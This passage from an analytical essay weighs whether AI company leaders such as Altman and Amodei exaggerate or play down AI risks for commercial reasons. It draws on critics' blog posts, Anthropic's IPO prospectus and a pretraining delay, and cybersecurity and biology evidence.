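Critics who see the leaders' optimism as salesmanship can point to Altman's essay. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, notes that the essay's title already makes superintelligence sound manageable. The newsletter supports rapid growth and takes the essay seriously, but says it is meant to persuade as well as inform. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi), is harsher. Mowshowitz thinks Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be.

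Altman predicts in his essay that some things will go really wrong, so Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) goes too far in describing the essay's thesis as "all upside". A better criticism is that he doesn't mention the people who would make things go wrong.

Altman's tone had changed little a year later. In July 2026, the month OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that he was already looking beyond superintelligence to what comes next.

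OpenAI published its framework for severe risks before Altman wrote his essay, so its analysis of those risks did not lag behind its public optimism. Analysis does lag at xAI. At most developers, it also lags for fraud, stalking and sexual imagery, which customers are far more likely to encounter than a biological weapon.

Altman's message in September also counts against a purely commercial motive, since executives don't usually tell the public that their industry should improve its products more slowly. But he didn't specify a pace, so agreeing committed him to little, and OpenAI had released two more models by late November.

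### Danger as an advertisement

Some people suspect instead that companies exaggerate danger to show how powerful their models are. The National mentions accusations that they generate panic for this purpose. The suspicion goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 and the feared harms never appeared.

Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus when Amodei published his September essay, so critics could now argue that the essay was meant to promote the share sale. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read it. Quartz had earlier described Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement.

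The most detailed version of this criticism is in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. It reports that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October listed the delayed pretraining run among the risks for investors. The company began trading on 19 November, and 11 days later Amodei presented the delay to the public as a safety measure. The blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But only Anthropic knew the original date, and the products it sells came out on schedule.

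Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that the warning worked as advertising, because a change to a stock index forced some funds to buy the shares that day, according to the same post.

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence against exaggeration. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, while an older model produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. These are the company's own results, but The Decoder notes that outside specialists had seen a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or poor for months, until "the world switched". He was describing AI tools in general, so he didn't confirm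 Anthropic's figures for Mythos.

The evidence is weaker for biology, because Anthropic's own measurements look more alarming than the results of the laboratory trial. This makes exaggeration more plausible, but an honest company might also err on the side of caution when the worst outcome is an epidemic.

Companies that only wanted to advertise danger would probably avoid paying for safeguards. Amodei writes that the filters that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, though outsiders can't check this figure. He worries that competitors could save the money by removing their filters.

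Some well-informed critics complain that Amodei plays the danger down. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur against people more worried than he is, and that he rules out action that would require sacrifices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. These criticisms don't prove Amodei gets the balance right, but if he were trying to frighten people into buying Claude, he would have little reason to tell them the odds are good.

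### Different audiences

Benefits and risks can both be real, and leaders may discuss them with different people. Amodei openly treated them separately, writing one essay about the good that AI could do and another about the harm. Anthropic described its delay to investors as a possible loss of revenue and to everyone else as responsible behaviour, and both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI's framework and Altman's essay don't contradict each other on any fact either.

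Even if this explains most of the texts, it doesn't excuse the omissions. According to Ars Technica, nearly 600,000 people read Altman's essay. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, and probably few ordinary customers will read it. So the largest audience, which includes the people scammers and stalkers will target, hears mostly about benefits.

Leaders could easily fix part of this. Altman could have added a sentence about biological weapons and cyberattacks with a link to OpenAI's framework, much as Amodei linked to Anthropic's documents in September. The chief executive of Wren's maker couldn't do the same for stalking until someone at the company had written the analysis.
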